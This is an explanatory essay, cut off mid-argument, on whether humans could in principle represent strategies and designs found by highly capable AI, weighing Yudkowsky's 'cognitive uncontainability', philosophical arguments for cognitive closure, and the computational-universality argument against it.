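# Can humans represent what a capable AI finds? Strong and weak claims that its solutions are out of human reach

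## The two claims and how to state them

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often predict that very capable systems will find strategies, designs and proofs beyond human understanding. This could mean two things. The strong claim is that no human could ever represent some of these solutions, even with unlimited help and time. The weak claim is that humans could represent them, but nobody has yet done the searching or learning required. Representing a solution means having a description of it, in the head or with the help of paper and machines, that is accurate enough to reason from. The two claims have very different consequences for anyone who hopes to supervise such a system. People easily confuse them, and a well-known illustration that seems to support the strong claim in fact supports the weak one.

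### The air conditioner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), imagined someone from about a thousand years ago who wants a cooler house. This person understands the problem and may have sensible ideas, such as building where the weather is milder or running water from a stream through the living room, but would not think of an air conditioner. Even if someone showed them the blueprint for one, they would see no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they don't know how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

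Yudkowsky, a theorist of the risks from advanced AI, used the example to explain his term "cognitively uncontainable". An agent is uncontainable in this sense, relative to us and within some domain, when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but quite containable outside it, since the novice knows that the program will not reach out and tip the table. Tic-tac-toe is so small that people can play it perfectly, and even a perfect opponent can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than we are, since even a fairly unintelligent program will surprise people if it searches a part of the solution space (the set of all candidate solutions to a problem) that they find hard to handle.

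The air conditioner illustrates what he called strong cognitive uncontainability. The agent knows facts that we do not, and uses them to devise strategies that we would not recognise in advance as good. Even if we were told the exact plan, we would not expect it to work until someone told us those facts. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, the online reference work where Yudkowsky published these ideas, concludes that people in this position cannot easily set a low upper limit on how well the agent might do. Someone in the tenth century, for example, would have done badly at working out the limits of twentieth-century technology from the physics of their own time.

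The case that we will often be in the householder's place starts with domains that are rich and only partly known. Yudkowsky's example is human psychology, which looks very complicated, has many unmapped pathways, and has produced surprising exploits before. He also argues from history. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both were the same species, and he doubts that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. He expects fewer surprises in domains that look thoroughly known. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so it is safe to say that no intellect, however great, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations, is weak evidence against surprises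 as large as faster-than-light travel, because undiscovered physics that allowed it would make their absence even harder to explain.

The two sides are partly compatible, because each may be right about different domains. A machine might be strongly uncontainable in persuasion and containable in chemistry. But the arguments on both sides concern facts that people lack and could learn. The householder has the same kind of brain as a modern engineering student and would need some years of schooling to catch up. Even the induction from history supports the weak claim, because the gap between those two centuries was large and humans closed it by learning. Yudkowsky's "strong" uncontainability is therefore a version of the weak claim, in the terms defined above.

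Yudkowsky's condition was that nobody runs the air conditioner or explains it. If someone switched it on, the householder would know within minutes that it worked, even without the schooling. Something similar happened when the air conditioner first appeared. According to 99% Invisible's *Thermal Delight*, a company printing the humour magazine *Judge* hired a young engineer, Willis Carrier, because moist air was warping its paper and keeping the ink from setting. Carrier's system removed the moisture by pumping air over coils cooled with ammonia. It also cooled the room, which was not what he had set out to do, and the employees recognised the benefit without any knowledge of thermodynamics and started eating their lunch there.

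Yudkowsky raises the strong claim only as an open question, asking whether a superintelligence could have a power that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen it at work. We would then be like a chimpanzee that comes across an air conditioner, which no amount of teaching would help it understand. Philosophers call this condition cognitive closure, the supposed inability in principle of a type of mind to form certain concepts or true theories. Yudkowsky's later work leans against a related claim, that intelligence itself is beyond explanation. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies his book with Nate Soares, cites vitalism, the once widespread belief that chemistry and physics could never account for life, as one of many failed claims that something could not be explained. This applies only loosely to the strong claim, which is about what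 an intelligent machine might find. Still, the poor record of such claims is some reason to ask for an argument each time one is made.

### What "can" leaves out

Much of the confusion comes from the word "can". Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, gives an account of the word that applies here almost unchanged. To say that something can happen, on his account, is to say that it is compossible (possible together) with certain facts, and the context settles which facts. An ape can't speak Finnish, because the facts about its larynx and nervous system rule that out. The same kinds of facts about Lewis didn't rule it out, so in one sense he could speak Finnish. But he had never learnt it, so he couldn't speak it once the facts about his training were counted too. On the strong claim, humans are like the ape, and on the weak claim they are like Lewis, who lacked only the training.

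The account needs some repair. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that if "compossible" means logically compatible, then even the ape can speak Finnish, since there is no contradiction in an ape with an ape's larynx speaking Finnish. He adds that his own speaking Finnish is compatible with Donald Trump's being President, which hardly gives him the ability relative to that fact. So the facts must be relevant to the ability, and something more than logic, presumably the laws of nature, must connect them to it. Garrett also reports a complaint by the philosopher James Van Cleve that a man threatened by a crocodile wants to know whether he can escape, and it doesn't help him to hear that he can relative to some facts and cannot relative to others.

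People who worry about AI are in much the same mood as that man. The best we can do for them is list the facts that matter and ask which of those facts could change with more effort or better help.

### The general form

Any claim about reach can take the form "solution S is accessible to a person or group P, with aids A, within budget B, to standard G." Aids are anything that extends the unaided mind, such as writing, notation, computers, other people or an AI teacher. The budget includes time, and money or computing power where those are limited. If a claim leaves any of these terms unstated, two people can disagree about it and both be right.

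The standard G needs the most care, because "understand" covers at least four different achievements. A person may be able to state the solution, as the householder could by copying out the blueprint. They may be able to follow each step and see why it is there. They may be able to predict new cases, such as what the machine will do on a damp day or with half the gas gone. Or they may simply recognise that the solution works, as Carrier's colleagues did at lunch. A person can have one of these abilities without another. Carrier's colleagues recognised a solution they could not have followed, and a student may follow every line of a proof but be unable to prove a slightly different theorem. Representing a solution requires more than stating it, since a copied blueprint gives its owner nothing to reason from. Correct predictions in new cases are the best sign that someone has represented the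 solution.

Acc(S, P, A, B, G) means that S is accessible to P, with aids A, within budget B, to standard G. A₀ and B₀ are the aids and budget that P has used so far. For a fixed G, the two claims differ in their quantifiers over A and B.

Strong claim: for every permitted A and every B, not Acc(S, P, A, B, G).

Weak claim: for some permitted A and some B, Acc(S, P, A, B, G), but not Acc(S, P, A₀, B₀, G).

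For any solution that people have not yet reached, exactly one of the two claims is true. Both claims concern a single solution, while the popular prediction concerns everything a machine might find. It is therefore also possible that people could learn any one solution with a large enough budget, but that no fixed budget would be enough to learn them all. Suppose a system produces one new design a day and each takes a team a month to learn. The team could learn any design it chose, but it would still fall further behind every day.

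Whether the strong claim is true depends on what the definitions count as "permitted". If paper is forbidden, the claim is true of long division by large numbers, for example. Permitting every aid may also make it false just as easily, because a person with unlimited external storage could follow simple rules and so simulate another mind that does the understanding. Yudkowsky set this case aside as trivial. Whether it is as trivial as he thought depends on computational universality, the principle that one general-purpose computer can, given enough memory and time, do whatever any other can.

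The time budget raises a similar problem. If humans are allowed "any amount of time", a solution that took longer to learn than the expected lifetime of the universe would fall under the weak claim, even though it would be out of reach in practice. *Are human brains universal*, an essay on a web forum, denies that superintelligences could do useful things that humans are fundamentally incapable of, and it counts as out of reach whatever humans could never accomplish in that lifetime. The word "useful" is just as necessary as the time limit, because otherwise a meaningless puzzle that no human could solve would be enough to make the strong claim true. *Davidmanheim's Shortform* points out that unsolvable puzzles are easy to make, and asks instead whether important domains have solutions that a superintelligence could understand robustly and humans could not.

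### Whose reach?

So far P has been "humans", without specifying which humans. In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant holds that the brain is a universal learner. On this view, some concepts are too large for working memory, but pen, paper and laptop make up for that, and an intelligent person with enough motivation, resources and time can grasp anything. Someone asks in reply whether this is true of a person with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90, and at which score it becomes true and why. The questions show that "a human can" has so far meant "some humans can". They don't refute the claim, but anyone who believes in a threshold has to explain what changes at it.

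Whether a solution is out of human reach can depend on whether we mean one person or a civilisation. Someone who reads a hundred pages a day would need about 274 years to read a proof of ten million pages, so no individual could finish it, even with aids, unless the aids reduced the amount of reading. A thousand people who divided the pages among themselves could finish in a hundred days. The group would then have followed every step, although no single member would have. It is less clear that dividing the work would let the group predict what the proof's method will do with a new theorem, since that may require one person to hold several distant parts of the proof in mind together.

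The same parameters distinguish the ways a machine might be ahead. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, sets out his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, so it has a larger B. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, so it has a different P. Neither gives any reason to expect solutions that people could not represent with more time or more colleagues. Of the three, only a quality superintelligence could support the strong claim. It can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot, which Bostrom explains by comparison with the difference between humans and other animals, though the guide says only that humans can't do these tasks "in practice". Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually bring about the others,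 and so get the same tasks done indirectly, but people who build a machine that solves a problem have not thereby represented the solution.

The phrase "in practice" has also caused trouble in the philosophy of science. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. He called it essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, observes that plain opacity can end as the agent learns, but essential opacity cannot. This distinction is very close to the one between the weak and strong claims. But Humphreys went on to write that most simulations involve computations so fast and complex that no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand them, and San Pedro takes this to mean that such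 simulations are essentially opaque. Speed and number of steps affect how much time and effort it takes to follow a calculation, and one that is far too long for anyone to check may still consist entirely of steps a schoolchild could understand.

San Pedro's example shows how expert knowledge can sometimes remove the difficulty. A pendulum of length L swings according to d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0, where θ is its angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For large swings, he treats the equation as one to solve by numerical simulation. For small swings, sin θ is very nearly θ, and the equation then has the solution θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the starting angle. A student can derive this solution and follow it line by line. He concludes that simulations need not always be opaque to us, but grants that the experts' knowledge may have absorbed the opacity instead of removing it.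 The simple formula is also a different solution, good only for small angles, so whoever learns it has represented a solution close to S rather than S itself.

Current writing about language models often leaves the matter open. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies Humphreys's term to them because neither users nor engineers can survey in real time the steps that lead to an output. It explicitly sets aside how much of this is due to features of physical reality and how much to a calculation of costs and benefits. In that discussion the computation is opaque, but the output may be a plain English sentence that anybody can read.

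### Finding and representing

A solution can be hard to find but easy to represent, as with the code to a ten-digit combination lock. A person trying one code a second without stopping would need about 317 years to try all 10¹⁰. Any code fits on one line, and anyone given the right one can check it at once by opening the lock. Ten thousand people with copies of the lock could try every code in under twelve days, and a computer making a million attempts a second could do it in under three hours. A twenty-digit code also fits on one line, but one person would need about three trillion years to try every possibility, more than two hundred times the age of the universe.

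So "no human would ever have found this" is no evidence for the strong claim. The lock is an extreme case, because a wrong code gives no hint about the right one, so cleverness is no more use than trying codes quickly. Arbital does not count such problems as rich. It describes them as an inaccessible peak surrounded by a perfectly flat valley, and says an advanced agent might do no better on them than a person. Cleverness does help in chess. Yudkowsky points out that if you could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you could play at least as well as it does by making those moves. Someone who can't predict the moves has failed to find them. Once a move is on the board, a child can write it down, but a master may need a long evening to see why it is good. The lock is different, because checking a code is as easy as stating it.

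The cases so far fall into grades, according to what people lack and what would supply it. In a grade not yet covered, people have an accurate description of something but no grasp, meaning an intuitive feel for how it works. For example, nobody can picture ten-dimensional geometry, but people reason about it reliably. If G is set at grasp, the strong claim is easy to support but much less alarming, since the mathematicians get the right answers anyway. Only the last row of the table supports the strong claim when G is set at representation.

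| Grade | What people lack | What would make it good | Example | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly to find | The solution itself | More search, or a hint | The code of a ten-digit lock | Weak |
| Missing facts | Information, in terms they already have | Someone who tells them | The boiling point of ammonia, for a person who knows that evaporation cools | Weak |
| Missing concepts that people can learn | The ideas they need to read the description | Teaching | An electric compressor, for the tenth-century householder | Weak |
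| Describable but not graspable | An intuitive sense of how it works | Perhaps nothing, but they can reason without it | Geometry in ten dimensions | Weak |
| Not representable at all | Any description they could reason from | Nothing | An air conditioner, for a chimpanzee | Strong |

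## Arguments that some concepts are closed to the human mind

Several philosophers have argued that some truths are to us what the air conditioner is to a chimpanzee. Their case has four steps:

1. The human mind is an evolved organ.
2. Every evolved organ has limits that follow from its structure.
3. Other animals cannot represent some truths that we can.
4. So there are probably some truths that we cannot represent.

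One argument that some concepts are closed to the human mind relies on the limits of organs, and another relies on the comparison with animals. An objection to one may not apply to the other.

### The argument from the structure of the mind

According to *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014), the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor argued that anything that learns must have some built-in structure. A brick has none, and it can't learn or believe anything. But built-in structure also limits which beliefs a mind can hold. Fodor called a mind "epistemically bounded" if these limits are significant, which Vlerick takes to mean that they shut out some true and non-trivial beliefs. Fodor could not see how any realistic psychology would avoid the conclusion that our minds are bounded. He also held that every basic concept is innate, even that of a proton, and that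 people make new concepts only by combining the ones they already have. If so, people may lack some of the innate concepts that a true science needs.

The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion by comparing science with language. He thought that children have an innate universal grammar, which lets them pick up any human language but not, in the same way, a language with a different kind of grammar. He suggested that people also have a "science-forming faculty", which lets them reach some theories but not others that alien scientists might find. He therefore distinguished problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they cannot. Heredity, for example, was a problem in this sense even before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Neither Chomsky nor Fodor claimed to know which of today's open questions are mysteries.

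Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, adds that our minds evolved to deal with stable, middle-sized things, some of which we need to eat and some to avoid. The very small is nothing like this, so he thinks we should not expect our minds to suit all of reality. The example also counts against his argument, since we know how strange the very small is only because physicists with such minds managed to describe it.

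The case for closure assumes that there can be truths nobody can think. Thomas Nagel defended that assumption in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He was a realist in the sense that he thought what exists doesn't depend on what we can conceive, so the world may contain things we could never form an idea of. Realism makes closure possible but doesn't establish it, because a realist could still believe that people happen to be able to conceive of everything that exists.

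### McGinn's missing property

Colin McGinn went further and named a truth that he thought humans could not grasp. *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) also gave the definition of cognitive closure that his critics work from. A type of mind M is cognitively closed to a property P, or to a theory T, if and only if none of M's ways of forming concepts can lead it to grasp P or understand T. Closure is therefore relative to a kind of mind. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, and armadillos to elementary arithmetic, though humans are closed to neither. McGinn called closure absolute only where no possible mind could solve the problem.

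A mind that can't form a concept may still notice that it is missing something. McGinn imagined a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume believed ours are. It couldn't think of atoms, so it could never explain the things we use atoms to explain, but it might see that they needed explaining and remain puzzled for ever. McGinn thought we are in this position with consciousness.

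McGinn thought that some natural property P of the brain must account for consciousness, since brains plainly produce it and he did not believe in miracles. He then considered how we might discover P. Introspection shows us our conscious states, but not how they depend on the brain. When we look at the brain, we see things arranged in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain why there is any experience at all. The remaining option is inference, which is how people arrived at molecules without seeing them. But McGinn held that we form such concepts by extending what we observe, as when we think of a molecule as a very small object, and that we never need more than a physical explanation for physical observations. He concluded that we can't discover P by inference either.

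This is the strong claim about a single theory. Neither more time nor a large increase in general intelligence would help. McGinn wrote that our descendants would still fail, however large their frontal lobes grew, if they went on forming their concepts from perception and introspection. But he concedes that a similar argument by the philosopher John Locke now looks wrong. Locke thought that our ideas of matter depend on perception, and concluded that the true science of matter would always be beyond us.

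### Representing a theory without grasping it

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply that McGinn confused two meanings of "understanding". They first set three conditions for a claim of closure. The obstacle must lie in the mind, unlike the distance that stops any observer from seeing past the edge of the visible universe. It must hold in principle, so a shortage of time, interest or money does not count. It must also be complete, so that people could never come up with a true theory of the thing.

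People are representationally closed to a property if they cannot, in principle, produce the true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they cannot, in principle, get an intuitive grasp of it. A representation, on this account, must depend on its object in such a way that it would have been false if the object had been different, and understanding in the representational sense requires a coherent network of such representations. Whether the theory also "clicks" is irrelevant. This gives four predicaments that people can be in with respect to a property P:

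1. They can represent P, and they can grasp the true theory of it.
2. They can neither represent P nor grasp the true theory, which would make no sense to them even if someone handed it to them.
3. They cannot represent P, but they grasp a false theory of it.
4. They can represent P, but they cannot grasp the true theory.

People can understand Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy perfectly well although it is false, so a sense of understanding does not prove that a theory is true. Vlerick and Boudry describe people in such cases as grasping a false theory while closed to the truth. That is too strong by their own definitions, because closure means being unable in principle to reach the truth. Later astronomers found the true theory, so Ptolemy's followers had merely not found it yet. Their list of cases has no separate category for people who could reach the truth but have not yet done so.

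Vlerick and Boudry use quantum mechanics as an example of representing something without grasping it. They describe superposition as a particle being in two places at once, an idea that perhaps no human mind will ever find intuitive. Physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe particles' behavior accurately, and if the theory is broadly correct, they have represented what it describes. Vlerick and Boudry quote a remark attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman, that if you think you understand quantum mechanics, you don't. The remark doesn't establish that people will never grasp the theory, and they also cite the philosopher Robert McCauley's observation that a moving earth and deadly microbes once seemed just as absurd. Their argument requires only that physicists got the right answers without first finding the theory intuitive.

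They object that McGinn described bewilderment and inferred that no true theory was available, overlooking the possibility that we could have the theory and fail to grasp it. This is a little unfair, because he considered a very similar possibility in 1989. He asked whether we might already have the explanation of consciousness and still feel mystified because we know the brain through perception and our experiences through introspection. He thought not. If God gave us P, he wrote, we would no longer be puzzled. But this assumes that anyone who represented P would also grasp how it works, and quantum mechanics gives us reason to doubt that.

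The distinction between the two kinds of closure is a weaker objection to McGinn's argument about inference, which concerns how scientists form concepts rather than how a problem feels. Quantum mechanics is a problem for that argument too, since superposition is hard to see as an extension of anything people observe. But McGinn could still insist that physical data never require the particular concept that would explain consciousness, and the distinction does not refute this. Vlerick and Boudry say in a note that they have shown only that his argument fails, not that the human mind is open to every aspect of the world, or even to the ones he picked out.

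### What tools and other people add

Fodor's argument depends on a step from "there are ways in which we cannot think" to "there are things about which we cannot think". Vlerick accepts the first claim but denies that the second follows, because he thinks the inference confuses a representation with its object. Suppose one creature locates a point by a pair of coordinates, and another by dividing space into frames and repeatedly dividing the frame that contains the point. The second creature may never be able to think in coordinates, but it can locate the same point just as precisely. Similarly, a bat can locate a fly by echo and a frog can locate it by sight. Vlerick suspects that people who overlook this distinction imagine true thoughts as mirror images, with exactly one image for each fact. He prefers the philosopher Alvin Goldman's comparison with clothes, since different garments can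 fit the same body.

Limits on how we think don't necessarily limit what we can think about, but they could. Frames and coordinates both cover a whole space, but a creature that could measure distances only along one line would miss most of the plane, however precise its measurements became.

Vlerick also objects that the argument leaves out the tools people think with. McGinn once compared our cognitive weaknesses with our inability to fly, and Vlerick answers that we do fly, in aeroplanes. Science likewise depends on cooperation between people and across generations, and on mathematics, writing, instruments and computers. McGinn might reply that tools add power without changing the kind of thinking we do. Vlerick offers relativity as a counterexample. Kant had argued that people can conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but mathematics and other aids enabled Einstein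 to reject that picture.

The argument is weaker when the aid is another person. Vlerick compares a colour-blind man who learns from his wife which things are red to someone using litmus paper to detect acid. But a chemist with litmus paper can test a liquid that nobody has tested before, whereas the man needs his wife to look at each new tomato and cannot tell when she is wrong.

*Demystifying mysteries* (2022) adds metaphors and analogies to the list of aids. The chapter describes them as combinatorial and open-ended, and concludes that it is premature to declare anything closed. But Hofweber gives an example of an open-ended system that still has limits. Someone who starts with the whole numbers and only adds, subtracts and multiplies can go on forever without reaching a half.

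Vlerick grants that closure remains possible. Establishing it would require showing that no possible tool could make up for the limits of our brains, and nobody can survey the tools that people have yet to invent. Anyone who wants to prove from the success of past tools that nothing is closed faces the same difficulty.

### Testing the comparison with animals

If the argument from structure is inconclusive, more depends on the comparison with animals. Hofweber's example is a honeybee, which can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can imagine aliens or gods who are to us as we are to the bee, and who could name facts that we are unable to represent. He says those facts would be there whether or not such beings exist. *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (Oxford University Press) uses the example of a squirrel, which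 might live on the window sill of the Athens unemployment office and still be unable to represent the crisis. If some facts are similarly beyond us, they could also be common and close to us.

One objection is that a bee may have no concepts at all, in which case its failure is no evidence about creatures that do. Hofweber replies that we should still picture a scale of representational power, with the bee below us and more capable creatures above us. This reply assumes that those creatures could differ from us in the same way that we differ from the bee.

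Language and notation give some reason to doubt the analogy with other animals. Vlerick cites several researchers who think humans differ from other animals less in innate intelligence than in how we use it, above all by learning from one another. A person who grew up alone and without language would presumably know nothing about the Greek economy. The brain matters too, since a chimpanzee that grows up among people still doesn't learn economics. But if much of the gap comes from language, comparing brains alone overstates how far above us another creature could be.

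Hofweber's test for what is beyond us supports the same conclusion. A truth passes his "incommunicability test" if a creature that could represent it and had mastered our language could not communicate it to us, however hard it tried. We can't run this test on a squirrel, because we can't tell a squirrel anything, even facts about nuts that it already knows.

Counting systems differ in how many numbers they can name, and that scale has a top. One language might have number words only up to three, and another only up to a hundred. Decimal notation has a rule for writing the next numeral, so it can name every whole number, and no later system can improve on that. But numerals for whole numbers don't name fractions, so a system can be complete in one respect and limited in another. The comparison with animals therefore still gives us some reason, though a weaker one, to suspect closure. That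 reason disappears if human language and notation are complete in every respect that matters, as the physicist David Deutsch in effect maintains.

McGinn argued against the idea that a rational mind can come to grasp every concept. Someone blind from birth cannot form the concept of what it is like to see red, and none of us can conceive of a bat's experience of echolocation. He pointed out that these concepts are simple, so complexity isn't what puts them out of reach. His argument is plausible for concepts of experiences. But a blind physicist can measure the wavelength of red light and work out what a sighted person will call red. If a strategy, design or proof depends on such facts, the physicist can reason about it as well as anyone.

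### Whether the strong claim makes sense

Nobody can give an example of a truth that humans cannot represent, because stating one would mean representing it. Some people therefore suspect that the idea of such truths is incoherent. Hofweber answers that we can say true things about a fact without being able to state it, for instance that we are unable to state it. General arguments can thus give us reason to believe in such facts without examples.

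Donald Davidson raised a deeper objection in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He assumed that a set of concepts goes with a language, so that two groups have different schemes only if neither can translate the other. Suppose, then, that aliens speak a language in which most of what they say is true, but none of which we could ever translate. Davidson asked what "true" means here. Our best account of truth in a language comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a definition of truth to yield, for every sentence s of that language, a statement of the form

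s is true if and only if p

where p translates s into our own language. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation we have nothing to put in place of p, and so, according to Davidson, we have no idea what it would be for the aliens' sentences to be true. We would also have no good reason to regard their noises as speech. He was nearly as sceptical of partial failures. To interpret people at all, we must assume that they agree with us about most things, and we then have no clear way to tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

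The strong claim could be true even if we could translate part of the aliens' language. They could talk to us about the weather and still fail to get one theory across. Davidson's argument about partial failure applies to this case, but it shows at most that we would find such a failure hard to recognise, not that it couldn't happen.

Nagel answered by imagining people whose mental age is permanently nine, and who therefore cannot conceive of some things that we can. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that nothing lay beyond their concepts, the conclusion would be false, and we may be in the same position relative to more capable minds. Nagel considered Davidson's view a form of idealism, because it makes what exists depend on what we can think. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* replies on Davidson's behalf that a language may be able to state a truth that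 some of its speakers cannot conceive. Davidson could then hold that our language can express every truth, while allowing that some of those truths are beyond our understanding.

Nagel's example is better than the honeybee because the people in it have language. But he stipulates that they can't conceive of certain things. The two sides disagree about whether these people would still fail with unlimited time, good notation and a patient teacher.

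Later work tries to say more exactly what would be missing. Hofweber calls a fact "completely ineffable" if we couldn't think or say it even with unlimited time and memory, and this would happen if the fact needed a structure that our minds lack. Many of our sentences say that an object has a property, but explanations need a different form, "p because q". If some facts need this extra form, others may need forms that no human mind has. Hofweber sets aside two other limits. Some facts are only too long for us, such as the distance between every pair of grains of sand on earth. He estimates that there are about 10²⁴ grains, which makes roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs, so nobody could state all the distances, though anyone can state the distance between any two grains. He calls this fact "de facto ineffable". There may also be objects that we have no means of referring to, but a more capable creature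 could give us names for them.

Hofweber also argues from counting. Sentences are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so one could in principle put them all in a numbered list, but no such list can contain all the real numbers. For every real number r there is the fact that r is a real number, so there are more facts than sentences. But this example seems to show only that we lack names for most real numbers, and Hofweber has already decided to treat names as something others could supply. Counting alone also can't put a written strategy out of reach, because anything written down is a finite string.

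If there are facts that we cannot represent, it is odd that we never run into them. Hofweber explains this with the "sub-algebra hypothesis". Adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers only ever produces more whole numbers, so someone who knew only those operations would never suspect that there were fractions. Perhaps our concepts are similar, and whenever we can represent an event we can also represent its cause and its explanation. In that case, Hofweber argues in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018), we should be humble about metaphysics but not about ordinary inquiry. We might be wrong about whether everything is material, but we could still state why the sky is blue.

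This matters for solutions because a solution achieves a stated goal, usually by causing things we can observe. If the hypothesis is right, the strong claim could be false of almost every strategy or design anyone would want, even if a great many truths are beyond us. McGinn would have to disagree, since he thinks we can represent consciousness but not its explanation, much as people who had only whole numbers could learn to ask what one divided by two is but couldn't represent the answer.

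Hofweber's case for ineffable facts rests on an assumption that nearly everyone makes, but he finds good, though not conclusive, reason to reject it. If the assumption is false, there are no ineffable facts, and a form of idealism follows. In another essay, Hofweber (2018) argues for a version of idealism in which human minds are central to reality. Anyone who cites him in support of the strong claim should mention this.

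The philosopher Matti Eklund suggested in *Alien Structure* (2024) that we might need an alien language to express some features of reality fully, one whose kinds of expression, or ways of combining them, differ from ours. We could describe such features from outside, but our sentences could not display their structure as the aliens' sentences would. In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) replies that we can borrow the aliens' words. If angels use the word "flurg", we can let F refer to whatever they use "flurg" to refer to, and stipulate that the two words have the same logical form. He concludes that human languages can represent anything that any language can. We may still lack direct understanding, in which hearing a sentence is enough to make us entertain its content.

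However, a borrowed word doesn't give us much, because someone who knows only that F means whatever the angels mean by it can repeat what they say but can't work out what follows from it. Hofweber considers a similar trick, in which aliens give us a name for a truth and we say that it is true, and remarks that this might seem too shallow a victory. Richardson himself accepts that there may be facts we cannot represent in thought, because a method that works for public words may not work for minds.

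### A puzzling move at chess

Suppose a chess program gives up a rook for no visible reason and wins forty moves later. A grandmaster studies the game and is still puzzled. Let P be whatever makes the sacrifice good. Each of the four predicaments would lead to different results when the grandmaster judged similar sacrifices in new positions.

| Predicament | What the grandmaster has or could get | Judgements in new positions |
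|---|---|---|
| Represents P and grasps the theory | A true account that comes to feel natural | Right, with a sense of why |
| Neither | No true account, and no use for one if offered | Wrong, whatever the teaching |
| Grasps a false theory | A satisfying story, such as that the rook was doing nothing | Confident and often wrong |
| Represents P without grasping the theory | Rules or analysis that seem arbitrary but work | Right, with no feel for the reasons |

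We can't tell from puzzlement alone which row applies. The grandmaster may have hit a real limit, may have a sound analysis that never feels natural, or may need another month of study to reach a true account that makes sense. A grandmaster who is no longer puzzled may have found the true explanation or only a plausible one. Testing on new positions would separate some of these cases, and researchers have tested grandmasters this way after they studied a program's moves. But failure after one course of teaching would not show that all teaching must fail.

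In chess, though, one of the rows is ruled out. Whether the sacrifice wins depends only on the lines of legal moves that can follow it, and there are finitely many of them. A beginner who knows the rules can follow any one line. The full set would therefore explain why the sacrifice wins using only concepts that people have, though like the distances between the grains of sand, it may be far too long for anyone to read.

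## The argument that people can represent whatever a machine can

Some physicists and computer scientists think people could follow anything a machine might think, just as a beginner can follow any single line of chess moves. Any computation breaks down into steps that a patient person could carry out with pencil and paper. If an AI's thinking is a computation, they argue, none of it is beyond human understanding in principle, so the strong claim is false.

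### What universality means

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing asked what it means to follow a definite procedure. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations on paper, and Turing modeled his imaginary machine on that person. The machine has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a short list. It reads one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states, which record its place in the instructions. For each state and symbol, a table of rules specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

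A machine that adds one to a binary number needs few rules. It starts at the right-hand end. If the square holds a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square to the left. If the square holds a 0 or is blank, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011, which is eleven, it turns the last two digits into 0 and the next one into 1, giving 1100, which is twelve.

That machine can do only one thing, but Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. Given a tape containing another machine's rules and input, this machine looks up each rule and carries it out. Such a machine is called universal, and it can be very simple. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, mention universal Turing machines with fewer than two dozen rules. They also describe Rule 110, a system of black and white squares with only eight rules. Each rule sets a square's next colour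 based on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting row, the system can carry out any computation.

Some machines are weaker than a universal machine. A finite automaton can't check that every bracket in an arbitrarily long formula has a partner, because it has only a fixed number of states to keep count with and, unlike a machine that can do this, no tape to write on. A better design can make a universal machine faster, but it can't extend the range of things the machine can compute.

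The Church-Turing thesis, named partly after the logician Alonzo Church, connects these machines with computation in general. In *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson distinguishes two versions. On the traditional version, anyone who thinks about it for long enough will realise that Turing machines are what they meant by computation all along. Nobody can prove this as a theorem, because it ties an informal idea to a formal one. On the physical version, Turing machines can compute whatever anything in the physical universe can compute. This is a claim about nature and could turn out to be false. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a related principle, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* gives supernovas and the Big Bang as examples. If the principle is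 right, a universal computer can also simulate a brain.

### From computing to explaining

The argument against the strong claim has four steps:

1. An AI is a computation.
2. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation.
3. So a person can carry out any computation that an AI can.
4. So no part of an AI's thinking is closed to people in principle.

Today's AI systems are programs on digital computers, so the first premise is true of them. It would be false for a machine that used some physical process to compute what no Turing machine can. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that theorists have described such "hypercomputers". But nobody has built one, and a working one would refute the physical Church-Turing thesis.

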